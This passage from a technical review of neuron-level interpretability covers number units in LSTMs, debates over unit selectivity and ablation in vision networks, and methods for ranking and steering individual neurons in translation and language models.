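This count tends to rise with a word's position in the sentence, so they sampled 4,033 words in a way that separated the two. A linear regression on the hidden-state activations of all units predicted the count well on held-out words ($R^2 = 0.85$). A small group of units had weights more than three standard deviations from the mean. Zeroing the whole group lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than zeroing random groups of the same size did, although one of the five comparisons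 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

Only one unit in the group, 1150, had an easily interpreted pattern. Its activity rose from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb separated the two.

The connections of unit 1150 fit this pattern. Its weights to the forget gates of the number units, 776 and 988, are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average connection, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes the gates in the opposite directions, and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

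The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence for the number units. When Lakretz and colleagues zeroed each of the 1,300 units in turn, zeroing unit 1150 did not consistently reduce accuracy on the hard sentences to chance. Other inputs to the gates must be able to partly replace it. The evidence for its role comes from the size of its weights and the timing of its activity.

### Why short sentences survived every ablation

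No single ablation did much harm to the network's performance on sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy". To find out where else the network stored grammatical number, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988, and applied it to the later words of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets". For several words, the classifier still recovered the subject's number. Around "cars", its score fell to zero, where 0.5 is chance. It was systematically wrong there because the activations now encoded the number of the more recent noun.

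Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units in the second layer. Zeroing all ten reduced accuracy on every easy test significantly more than zeroing ten random units. The network thus stores number both in a pair of units that can hold it across another noun and in a larger group that cannot. When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always still encoded the right number. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that the short-range units interfered, but left this for later work.

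### Doubts from vision networks

Researchers at DeepMind had meanwhile asked a more general question about image classifiers: if a unit responds mainly to one class of image, does the network depend on it more? Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

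where $\mu_{max}$ is a unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit active only for dogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

They zeroed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity score. In the convolutional networks, which apply each filter across the whole image, they counted a filter's entire output as one unit. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a much larger network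 trained on ImageNet, they also found no sign that selective units mattered more.

Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading, and cited the sentiment neuron as one of the units that others had highlighted. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for output classes. Plural number is a feature of the input, so their result does not directly contradict that of Lakretz and colleagues.

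Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides what a unit contributes. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they zeroed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.06 points.

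For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Selectivity also predicted the drop in accuracy when Zhou and colleagues measured it on each unit's worst-hit class instead of averaging across classes. The singular unit in the LSTM was much like the bed unit, since removing it had little effect on the mixed test set but a very large effect on particular sentences.

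Two of the DeepMind researchers, Barrett and Morcos, accepted part of this in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review they wrote with the neuroscientist Macke. The review describes the correlation between selectivity and worst-class damage as significant but relatively weak, at about 0.22 in absolute value. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant even by this measure.

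### How redundancy hides a unit's role

Ablating one unit at a time can miss a unit's role when several units do the same job. Suppose three units each add 1 to a score when the subject is plural, and the network chooses the plural verb if the score is above 0.5. Zeroing one unit leaves a score of 2 and zeroing two leaves 1, so the network still chooses the plural verb. It chooses the wrong verb only when all three are zeroed. Single ablations would suggest that none of the three matters, even though they are the only units in this network that encode number.

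The short-range number units come close to this case, and the units that duplicate the sentiment neuron's information may be another example. Training methods such as dropout encourage duplication. Dropout switches off random units during training, so a network does better if it stores the same information in several units. Morcos and colleagues used dropout to train networks on randomly assigned labels, which the networks could only memorise. The networks' performance held up until about as many units were removed as dropout had switched off in training, and then fell quickly.

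Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed neurons cumulatively, starting with those that scored highest or lowest on measures such as selectivity. When they ranked all the neurons of a network together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked each layer separately, the more selective neurons were more important, at least in networks that used ReLU.

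They explain the difference by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend inside each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in deeper layers tend to be more selective, and Morcos and colleagues had found that ablations in early layers do more harm. Less selective neurons therefore look more important when the layers are pooled. This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues had also examined layers separately and found no positive relationship between selectivity and importance. But they had removed one unit at a time, so redundancy could have hidden such a relationship.

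*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units are important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. Amjad and colleagues point to its finding that removing two units together often caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

A large effect from ablating a single unit, such as unit 776 or 988, is easier to interpret than a null result because it shows that the rest of the network did not compensate for the loss. The size of the effect may still depend on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, whereas Amjad and colleagues found a few cases in which using the average did slightly less damage.

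### Training networks without selective units

Ablation also says nothing about whether a network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. Training minimises the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ suppresses selectivity and a positive one increases it.

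On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha$ to −1 cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy did not drop back to its original level until selectivity had fallen to 0.12. On CIFAR-10, a different network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ the Tiny ImageNet network scored only about 25%.

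A network could satisfy the new term by merely rotating the class information away from the individual units' axes. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as they suppressed the selectivity of individual units more strongly, although it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

These experiments show that image classifiers can work with little class selectivity, but a network that has selective units may still use them. An LSTM trained to avoid number units might well handle agreement in another way, but the one Lakretz and colleagues studied would still depend on units 776 and 988. Leavitt and Morcos also caution that they tested only convolutional image classifiers.

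In a position paper from the same year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos sketch a more demanding test of single units. The experimenter zeroes neurons selective for some feature and checks whether accuracy on inputs containing that feature falls in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. The experimenter then repeats the test with directions spread across many units and compares the damage. Lakretz and colleagues had measured the damage on the relevant sentences, but had not compared it with the damage from removing spread-out directions.

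### Number in transformers

Transformers have no forget gate or memory cell, so a number unit like 776 could not work the same way in them. Attention can instead retrieve information from the subject when the model predicts the verb. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons involved in subject-verb agreement in several sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and in two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They adapted the sentence templates from Lakretz and colleagues.

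Instead of setting a neuron to zero, they gave it the value it would have had if the subject's number had been different. For the prompt "The athlete", let $y$ be the probability of "confuse" divided by that of "confuses". They replaced one neuron's activation with its activation for "The athletes", left everything else alone, and computed

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y_{\text{neuron swapped}}}{y_{\text{original}}} - 1$$

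averaged over 300 prompts for each sentence structure. If the wrong form starts out at a fiftieth of the probability of the right one, $y$ is 0.02, and a neuron that raises it to 0.03 has an effect of 0.5. Changing the subject itself might take $y$ from 0.02 to 50, an effect of 2,499. For adjacent subjects and verbs in GPT-2, this total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000. An advantage over zeroing is that the replacement is a value the neuron really takes in a similar sentence.

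In GPT-2, the indirect effects grew steadily towards the last layers when the verb directly followed its subject. If even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, which resemble the LSTM's separate treatment of short and long distances. XLNet showed a single pattern for all sentences, which Finlayson and colleagues conjecture is because it trains on many different orderings of the words.

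They did not report a transformer counterpart of unit 776, but their analysis was not well suited to finding one. Their layer-by-layer results average the 5% of neurons with the largest effects, about 51 of the 1,024 in each layer of GPT-2 Medium. They also swapped neurons one at a time, so redundancy could have hidden the effects of some neurons. In larger models, the peak effects were smaller and more spread out across layers.

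The most influential neurons overlapped more between sentence structures that were grammatically similar. The match was best in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, which Finlayson and colleagues chose to display for that reason. Later work extended the question to other kinds of agreement, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that they share units. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) objects that probing studies of shared mechanisms do not verify that the components they identify affect the model's behavior.

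In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied number in detail using learned features instead of neurons as the unit of analysis. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They worked mainly with Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and repeated part of the analysis in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

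Nearly all the number features they found on nouns mark the plural, so the singular appears to be the default, whereas the LSTM had separate units for singular and plural. In Gemma, giving the main plural feature its singular value moved the model's choice of verb 56% of the way from plural to singular in one set of sentences, while the reverse swap moved it only 26% of the way. In Llama the asymmetry was reversed, with corresponding figures of 46% and 69%. Finlayson and colleagues had suggested that the plural was the default in GPT-2, because the model was always more confident about verbs with plural subjects. The two studies used different models and measures, and neither settles the disagreement.

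The distance between subject and verb also matters in Pythia-70m. When the verb directly follows its subject, the model can predict the verb's form without using attention to move number between words. When other words intervene, attention copies the number to later positions, including some where it does not belong. In "The boys that the mother…", the plural signal from "boys" reaches the position where the model must predict the verb for "mother". Removing one feature there eliminated much of the resulting bias towards a plural verb. In the LSTM, by contrast, the short-range units were suspected of interfering with the long-range ones.

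Changing the unit of analysis did not eliminate redundancy. Solinsky and Pakhomov found groups of grammatical number features that behaved almost identically, and suspected that their autoencoders had split single features into several.

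## Ranking every neuron in translation and language models, 2018 to 2019

Lakretz and colleagues could test units by zeroing them one at a time because subject-verb agreement gives every test sentence a right answer. Most properties of language have no such test, and zeroing single neurons misses those whose function other neurons duplicate. Six researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) and MIT wanted a procedure that would rank all the neurons in any trained network by relevance, and they wrote two papers on this in late 2018. In one, Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by their relevance to a labelled property, such as part of speech, a method they called Linguistic Correlation Analysis. In the other, Bau and colleagues ranked neurons without labels, by whether separately trained networks had developed similar ones.

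Both papers mainly studied LSTM translation systems, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Dalvi and colleagues ranked all 2,000 neurons in the encoder's two layers, while Bau and colleagues ranked only the 500 in its top layer. Dalvi and colleagues also applied their methods to LSTM language models.

### Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe

Linguistic Correlation Analysis starts with an ordinary linear probe. Dalvi and colleagues ran the encoder over 20,000 sentences that automatic taggers had labelled, recorded the activations at every word, and trained a classifier to predict each word's tag. The classifier has one weight for every pair of neuron and tag. Training minimises

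$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{j,l}|\theta_{jl}| + \lambda_2 \sum_{j,l}\theta_{jl}^2$$

where $P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct tag $l_i$ of word $x_i$, and $\theta_{jl}$ is the weight of neuron $j$ for tag $l$. The other two terms are the L1 penalty, which Radford and colleagues had used for the sentiment classifier, and the L2 penalty. Statisticians call the combination an elastic net.

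The L1 and L2 penalties treat duplicate neurons differently. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2 whether the probe puts all the weight on one neuron or splits it equally. If one neuron is slightly more useful, the probe may put all the weight on it, and the other then falls to the bottom of the ranking. The L2 penalty is 4 if all the weight is on one neuron but only 2 if it is split equally, so it favours an equal split. Dalvi and colleagues wanted some of both effects because they expected networks to contain single specialised neurons as well as groups that represent a property together.

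They set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.00001 in all their experiments after testing different values on English part-of-speech tagging. The probe scored 93.40% at that setting, compared with 94.01% with no penalty. Raising $\lambda_1$ to 0.001 lowered accuracy to about 83%, and raising it to 0.1 lowered accuracy to 14.30%, presumably because the probe gave every word the same tag.

To turn the weights into a ranking, the algorithm starts with a share of the total weight, say 50%. For each tag, it takes the fewest neurons whose absolute weights together reach that share. It then raises the share and appends any new neurons to the ranking. Suppose four neurons have weights (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5) for nouns and (0.2, 3, 2, 0.8) for verbs, so each tag's weights total 6.

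| Share of the weight | Neurons for nouns | Neurons for verbs | Added to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 80% | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| 100% | all | all | 4 |

The real algorithm starts at 1% and increases in small steps, which gives the same order here. It treats all tags equally, so a neuron that matters only for a rare tag can enter the list as early as one that matters for nouns.

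Belinkov explained the reasoning in MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope*: "if this neuron is important, there should be a high weight that's learned". This can fail when neurons are duplicated. If ten identical neurons share a weight of 2, each gets 0.2 and may rank below a less informative neuron that has no duplicates. Later critics questioned more generally whether a probe's weights are a good basis for ranking neurons.

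### How much the probes knew beyond the word itself

A ranking built on a probe's weights can only be as good as the probe. Dalvi and colleagues compared their probe with a baseline that uses only the word itself. It assigns each known word its most frequent tag and each unknown word the most frequent tag overall.

| Task | Word-only baseline | Probe on the translation encoder | Probe on the language model |
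|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| English semantic tags | 84.2% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| French part of speech | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| French morphology | 89.5% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| German part of speech | 89.3% | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| German morphology | 83.7% | 87.3% | 86.5% |

For English parts of speech, a probe on 2,000 neurons beat the baseline by only 1.9 percentage points. Two French probes scored below the baseline, one for parts of speech in the language model and one for morphology in the translation encoder. The paper mentions only the first of these results.

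The small margins over the baseline make the rankings harder to interpret. A probe could get most of its score by recognising individual words and learning the usual tag of each. A highly ranked "verb neuron" might then respond to a set of common verbs rather than to verbs as a class. The results for semantic tags are better evidence, because the translation encoder's probe beat the baseline by 5.9 points on that task.

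Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, later measured memorisation directly when they applied the method to transformers. They assigned each distinct word a random tag and trained the probe to predict it. Probe selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task (it is unrelated to the class selectivity that Morcos and colleagues measured). For parts of speech in BERT, a probe on all 9,984 neurons had an accuracy of 96.2% but a selectivity of only 14.5 points, so it predicted about 82% of the random tags correctly. With the 499 top-ranked neurons, accuracy barely changed, at 95.9%, but selectivity rose to 31.8 points. Durrani and colleagues take the rise as a sign that their selection works, but part of it would probably appear with any 499 neurons, because a probe with a twentieth of the weights can memorise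 less.

### Keeping only the top or the bottom of the ranking

Dalvi and colleagues tested their rankings in two ways. In the first, they kept only the top or bottom neurons in the probe's input, set the rest to zero, and tested the probe without retraining it. In the second, they retrained the probe on the neurons they had kept. The results for English parts of speech were as follows.

| | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
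|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation encoder, same probe | 69.8% | 15.8% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| Translation encoder, retrained probe | 89.1% | 80.6% | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| Language model, same probe | 54.2% | 18.4% | 72.4% | 24.7% |
| Language model, retrained probe | 85.8% | 62.4% | 89.4% | 79.2% |

The large gap without retraining is almost guaranteed. The bottom neurons rank lowest because the probe gives them tiny weights, so a probe that receives only those neurons has almost no usable input. Its score of 15.8% is close to the 14.30% that the probe got under the heaviest penalties. The test confirms that the probe relies on its large weights, but it is weak evidence of where the network stores the information.

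Retraining is more informative. In the translation encoder, a probe retrained on the 200 neurons that the method rated least relevant still reached 80.6% accuracy, only 8.5 points below one retrained on the top 200. Information about parts of speech is therefore spread through the whole encoder, though somewhat concentrated in the top-ranked neurons, as Dalvi and colleagues also concluded. They suggested that the method could help make models smaller, since the top 20% of neurons recovered most of the full probe's accuracy. But in English part-of-speech tagging, the top 20% reached 91.2%, slightly below the word-only baseline.

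Probes retrained on the top and bottom neurons differed more in the language models, by an average of 25.5 points, than in the translation encoders, where the average was 12.8. These averages cover parts of speech in three languages and English semantic tags. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation systems distribute information more, but warn that the architecture could be responsible, because the encoder read in both directions and the language model in only one. If that left the language model with half as many neurons, its bottom 10% was also half as large. German also raised the language models' average considerably, with a gap of 45.5 points.

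The 2018 experiments compared the top of the ranking with the bottom but not with neurons picked at random. Durrani and colleagues added that comparison for transformers. Without retraining, the top 20% of BERT's neurons scored 90.2% on parts of speech, a random 20% scored 28.5% and the bottom 20% scored 16.9%. On chunking, which marks where phrases begin and continue, a random 20% did much better, with 75.8% against 89.0% for the top neurons. They also changed how they set the penalties, choosing the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that maximise

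$$S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

Here $A_t$ and $A_b$ are the accuracies with only the top 20% and only the bottom 20% of neurons, $A_z$ is the accuracy without penalties, and $A_l$ is the accuracy with them. The formula favors a wide gap between top and bottom neurons, so a wide gap in the later test is partly a result of the tuning. The advantage over random neurons is less open to that objection.

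### Which properties needed few neurons

The ranking for a single tag also gives a rough measure of how concentrated a property is in a few neurons. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons needed to reach 25% of a tag's total weight in the translation encoders. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen. The full stop, English question adverbs such as "where" and German postpositions needed fewer than ten, and the names of the months needed only a couple. Place names were spread widely across neurons.

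The pattern follows the distinction in linguistics between open classes, which keep gaining new members, and closed classes, which are small and fixed. It may reflect the size of the classes more than how the network organises grammar, since a neuron that picks out the twelve months is simpler to learn than one that picks out every noun. A fairer comparison would use classes with the same number of different words. The neuron counts also depend on the penalties, since a stronger L1 penalty would concentrate the weight on fewer neurons.

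Some neurons are easy to interpret from the words that activate them most. The top ten words for neuron 1925 in the English–French system are nine months and "presidential". All ten of the top words for neuron 1590 are numbers. Neuron 1960 responds to "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", but also to "whether" and "appeal". Neuron 1902 distinguishes two kinds of verb by the sign of its activation, which is strongly positive at "Supports" and strongly negative at "misappropriated". A method that listed only its highest activations would miss the second kind.

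Dalvi and colleagues also looked for neurons that ranked near the top for more than one tag. All forms of adjective shared some neurons, while comparatives and superlatives also had their own. A single neuron stood out for the French future tense, and it corresponded to several neurons for finer tags that separate the singular from the plural future. They concluded that the model recognises a hierarchy of linguistic properties. This is a strong conclusion, because the tags themselves form a hierarchy. Every word tagged "future, third person singular" is also a future verb, so any network that tracked the future tense would show some overlap.

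### Ranking neurons by whether other networks have them

A probe can find only properties that someone has labelled. Bau and colleagues started from the idea that networks trained separately on similar tasks will learn similar properties, so a neuron with close counterparts in other networks is probably useful. Earlier work on image networks had compared neurons in this way.

They trained 18 systems on United Nations documents, three for each of six tasks, with 500,000 sentences apiece. Five tasks were translation from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish. The sixth was to reproduce the English input, which makes the network an autoencoder. They then ran the systems over the same text and correlated the activations of neurons in different systems. Write $x_i^m$ for neuron $i$ of model $m$, and $\rho$ for the correlation between two neurons over all the words. Two of their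 four scores are

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\;m' \neq m} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m}\; \max_j |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

MaxCorr is a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other models. MinCorr takes the neuron's highest correlation within each other model and uses the lowest of these. Suppose there are two other models, and neuron A's best matches in them have correlations of 0.95 and 0.30, while neuron B's have 0.80 and 0.75. MaxCorr ranks A first, while MinCorr ranks B first because B has a good match in both models.

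MaxCorr uses an absolute value because a neuron's sign is arbitrary, as it was for the sentiment unit. The version Dalvi and colleagues used has no absolute value as printed, so it would miss a counterpart with the opposite sign.

The other two scores allow for properties that one network concentrates in one neuron and another spreads across several. Regression ranking predicts a neuron's activation from a weighted sum of all the neurons in another model, and ranks neurons from lowest to highest mean squared error. A neuron can rank high on this score without having a single counterpart in the other model. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) ranks directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. It first reduces each model's activations to the directions that account for 99% of their variance. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each model, whose values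 correlate best, then the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Bau and colleagues do not report a baseline with rotated axes, so it is hard to say how much of the correlation is due to the axes. De Varda and colleagues later computed such a baseline for transformers.

The method also worked on saved copies of one model from different stages of its training, which avoids the expense of training several models. When Bau and colleagues compared the final model with its own earlier versions instead of with other models, 34 of the top 50 neurons were the same for the English–Spanish system and 33 for English–Arabic. The assumption behind the method seems to hold less well between architectures. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), by researchers at MIT and QCRI, found that models with different architectures had rather similar representations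 but different individual neurons.

### Erasing the top neurons during translation

To test these rankings, Bau and colleagues zeroed neurons in the encoder's output and scored the resulting translations with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation.

In the English–Spanish system, erasing the top 50 neurons ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or regression lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Erasing five SVCCA directions, each of which combines many neurons, lowered it by 15 points. On average, erasing one of these directions thus lowered BLEU about ten times as much as erasing one top-ranked neuron, even though the LSTM architecture gives individual neurons a special status.

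Dalvi and colleagues repeated the test on all 2,000 neurons of their encoders. Erasing the top 50 again lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, although these were now only 2.5% of the neurons, and erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Erasing the top neurons also harmed the language models much more than erasing the bottom ones.

Dalvi and colleagues checked whether the cross-model ranking just picks out neurons with large or variable activations, which would do more damage when set to zero whatever they represent. They also ranked neurons by variance and by distance from the mean. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons were the same as in the cross-model ranking, and erasing neurons in these orders did less harm than erasing them in the cross-model order. Agreement between models therefore identifies neurons that the translation system depends on better than simple statistics from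 one model do.

Dalvi and colleagues then erased neurons from the English–French system in the order given by Linguistic Correlation Analysis. Erasing the top neurons for parts of speech or semantic tags harmed translation more than erasing the bottom of the cross-model ranking, but less than erasing the top of it. Erasing the semantic neurons did slightly more harm than erasing the part-of-speech neurons. The neurons that best predicted the tags were therefore not the ones that translation most depended on. The team had expected this because the probes were trained only to predict tags.

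### What the highest-ranked neurons track

The neurons that mattered most for translation often tracked something simpler than grammar. Bau and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's variance is explained by a word's position in the sentence or by its identity. In an English–Spanish system, position accounted for 92% of the variance in neuron 464 and 88% in neuron 342, the top two neurons under both MaxCorr and MinCorr. Neuron 260, which responds to "and" and "or", ranked third under both scores, and word identity accounted for 94% of its variance.

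Position neurons make up 13 of the top 20 neurons under MinCorr but only four under MaxCorr. Every translation system seems to need a record of position, and a single neuron can encode it, so position neurons have close counterparts in all the models. The neurons or directions that regression and SVCCA ranked highest tended to respond to particular words, such as "the". Bau and colleagues suggest that encoding a word's identity takes several neurons because each word carries several kinds of linguistic information.

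The position neurons also show a problem with erasing neurons by setting them to zero. Dalvi and colleagues found one with large negative values at the start of a sentence, values near zero in the middle and large positive values at the end. If other position neurons work like this, setting them to zero gives the decoder their mid-sentence value at every word instead of removing information about position. Some of the damage may therefore come from giving the decoder false information about position. Replacing each activation with the neuron's value at another word would help check this.

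Neurons lower in MaxCorr's ranking captured more varied properties. Neuron 120 detected plural nouns with an F1 score of 0.85 (F1 combines the share of plural nouns found with the share of detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect). Neuron 269 separated English nouns by the gender of their Spanish translations. Its activation was very positive for "islands" and "measures", which are feminine in Spanish, and very negative for "states" and "principles", which are masculine. English spelling doesn't show this gender, so the encoder must have learned it by training to produce correct Spanish.

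In most of the systems, one neuron was much better than any other at detecting whether a word was inside brackets or quotation marks. In one English–Russian system, the best neuron had an F1 of 0.81 and the second best had 0.15. But even this simple property was not always concentrated in one neuron. In one English–French system, the two best neurons scored 0.35 and 0.33, and the better one ranked only 228th by MaxCorr.

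One neuron responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, which is how list items begin in United Nations documents. The main advantage of a method without labels is that it can find neurons like this one, which respond to properties that researchers would be unlikely to label in advance.

Bau and colleagues found a neuron in an English–Arabic system whose activation was mostly positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. It responded correctly to irregular forms such as "held", but it also responded weakly to plural nouns such as "videos", probably because they end in "s" like "recalls". The team then looked up its closest match in each of the other systems. In most of the translation systems, the match was one of the best neurons for predicting tense, and often the best.

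Bau and colleagues conclude that tense emerges in translation systems but not in autoencoders, which only have to copy their input. Their figures support this for two of the three autoencoders, where the matching neuron had an F1 of zero. In the third, the matching neuron was the network's best tense neuron. Its F1 of 0.51 was about as good as those of the matches in two of the Russian systems, so copying evidently doesn't prevent a tense neuron from forming.

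### Steering tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues hoped that neurons could help correct biased translations. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she". In 2018, Google Translate translated the Turkish for "she/he is a doctor" as "he is a doctor" and the Turkish for "she/he is a nurse" as "she is a nurse". If a system had a gender neuron, a user who knew the right gender could set that neuron to match.

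They tested the idea on an English–Spanish system, using a set of sentences with known translations. One program tagged the tense, number or gender of the words in both languages, and another matched the English words to their Spanish counterparts. For every neuron in the encoder, they measured how well its activation at an English word predicted the property of the corresponding Spanish word. To do this, they modelled the activations for each value of the property, such as past or present, as a bell curve and checked which curve a new activation fitted best. They then tried to change the property in the translation. To change past tense to present, for example, they took every word with a past-tense translation, changed the activation of the most predictive neuron or neurons at that word, and translated the sentence again. They counted a success if the corresponding word in the new translation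 was in the present tense.

The new value was

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's average activation for the property to be changed and $\mu_2$ is its average for the desired one. With the symbols defined this way, $\beta$ has to be negative to move the activation towards the target. If the neuron averages −0.4 on past verbs and 0.4 on present ones, $\beta = -1$ sets it to 0.4, the present-tense average, and $\beta = -2$ overshoots to 1.2.

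Tense worked best. These are the results of changing the single most predictive neuron, at the most successful setting.

| Change attempted | Past | Present | Both | Neither | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 49% |

The original tense survived on its own in 7% of the past-to-present cases and 8% of the present-to-past ones. In the second row, 42% of the words no longer corresponded to any tensed word. Bau and colleagues call this a partial success because the old tense is gone. Some of these cases may be paraphrases, and others may be spoiled translations. BLEU fell by only about 2 points at the best success rate, so most of the text survived. Bau and colleagues don't report a success rate for changing an arbitrary neuron by a similar amount, which would show how much of the effect is specific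 to the tense neuron.

Number and gender were harder to control than tense. Changing the five best neurons for each property succeeded 37% of the time for number and 21% for gender, and changing more did not help. Bau and colleagues suggest that these properties are more distributed than tense. Spanish vocabulary may partly explain the result for gender. A Spanish verb has a past and a present form, but most nouns for things have a fixed gender, so the system can change the gender only by choosing another noun. In their examples, "questions" went from the feminine *cuestiones* to the masculine *temas*, and "parties" went from *partes* to *partidos*, which usually means political parties. The 21% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on words like "doctor" and "nurse", which have a form for each gender in Spanish. Belinkov told MIT News that the neurons might help to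 reduce gender bias, but called the method "still a work in progress".

As the value of a number neuron rose, the translation of "the interested parties" changed from the plural *las partes interesadas* to the singular *la parte interesada*, with the article and adjective correctly changed to match. At higher values it became *gran útil* ("great useful"), which is nonsensical but still singular. The tense examples used values of 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, so no sentence could produce these activations. The examples show that the decoder responds to each neuron in a consistent direction, but not how much the neuron contributes at its normal values.

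The protocol is still a clear advance on clamping the sentiment unit, because it changes the neuron only at the relevant word and counts the results over thousands of cases. But the neurons were chosen using labels, by how well they predicted the Spanish property, rather than by MaxCorr or MinCorr. So the successes are evidence that some predictive neurons affect the output. They aren't evidence for the cross-model ranking, which depends on the erasure experiments.

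### The NeuroX toolkit

The group released its methods as *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018), a software tool for exploring a trained model. A user chooses a ranking and clicks on a neuron to see the words that activate it most and a passage coloured by its activation, much as Karpathy had coloured text by hand. The user can also erase the neuron or set it to another value and see how the translation and its overall score change.

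The first version worked with only one translation library. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes a complete redesign that works with the transformers in the widely used Hugging Face library. The redesign includes several other ranking methods, the control task with random tags, and measures of how much different methods' rankings agree.

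## Linguistic neurons in pretrained transformers, from 2020

Linguistic Correlation Analysis ranks neurons by the weights of a single probe, which can be misleading when neurons carry the same information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead searched for the set of neurons from which a probe best predicts a linguistic property. No known method can, in general, find the best set of $k$ neurons without an impractical amount of searching.

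The usual compromise is a greedy search, which trains one probe on each of BERT's 768 layer-output neurons, keeps the best neuron, then trains 767 probes, each on that neuron plus one other, and so on. Choosing 50 neurons this way for one property in one language takes about 768 × 50 = 38,400 training runs.

### One Gaussian for each value of a property

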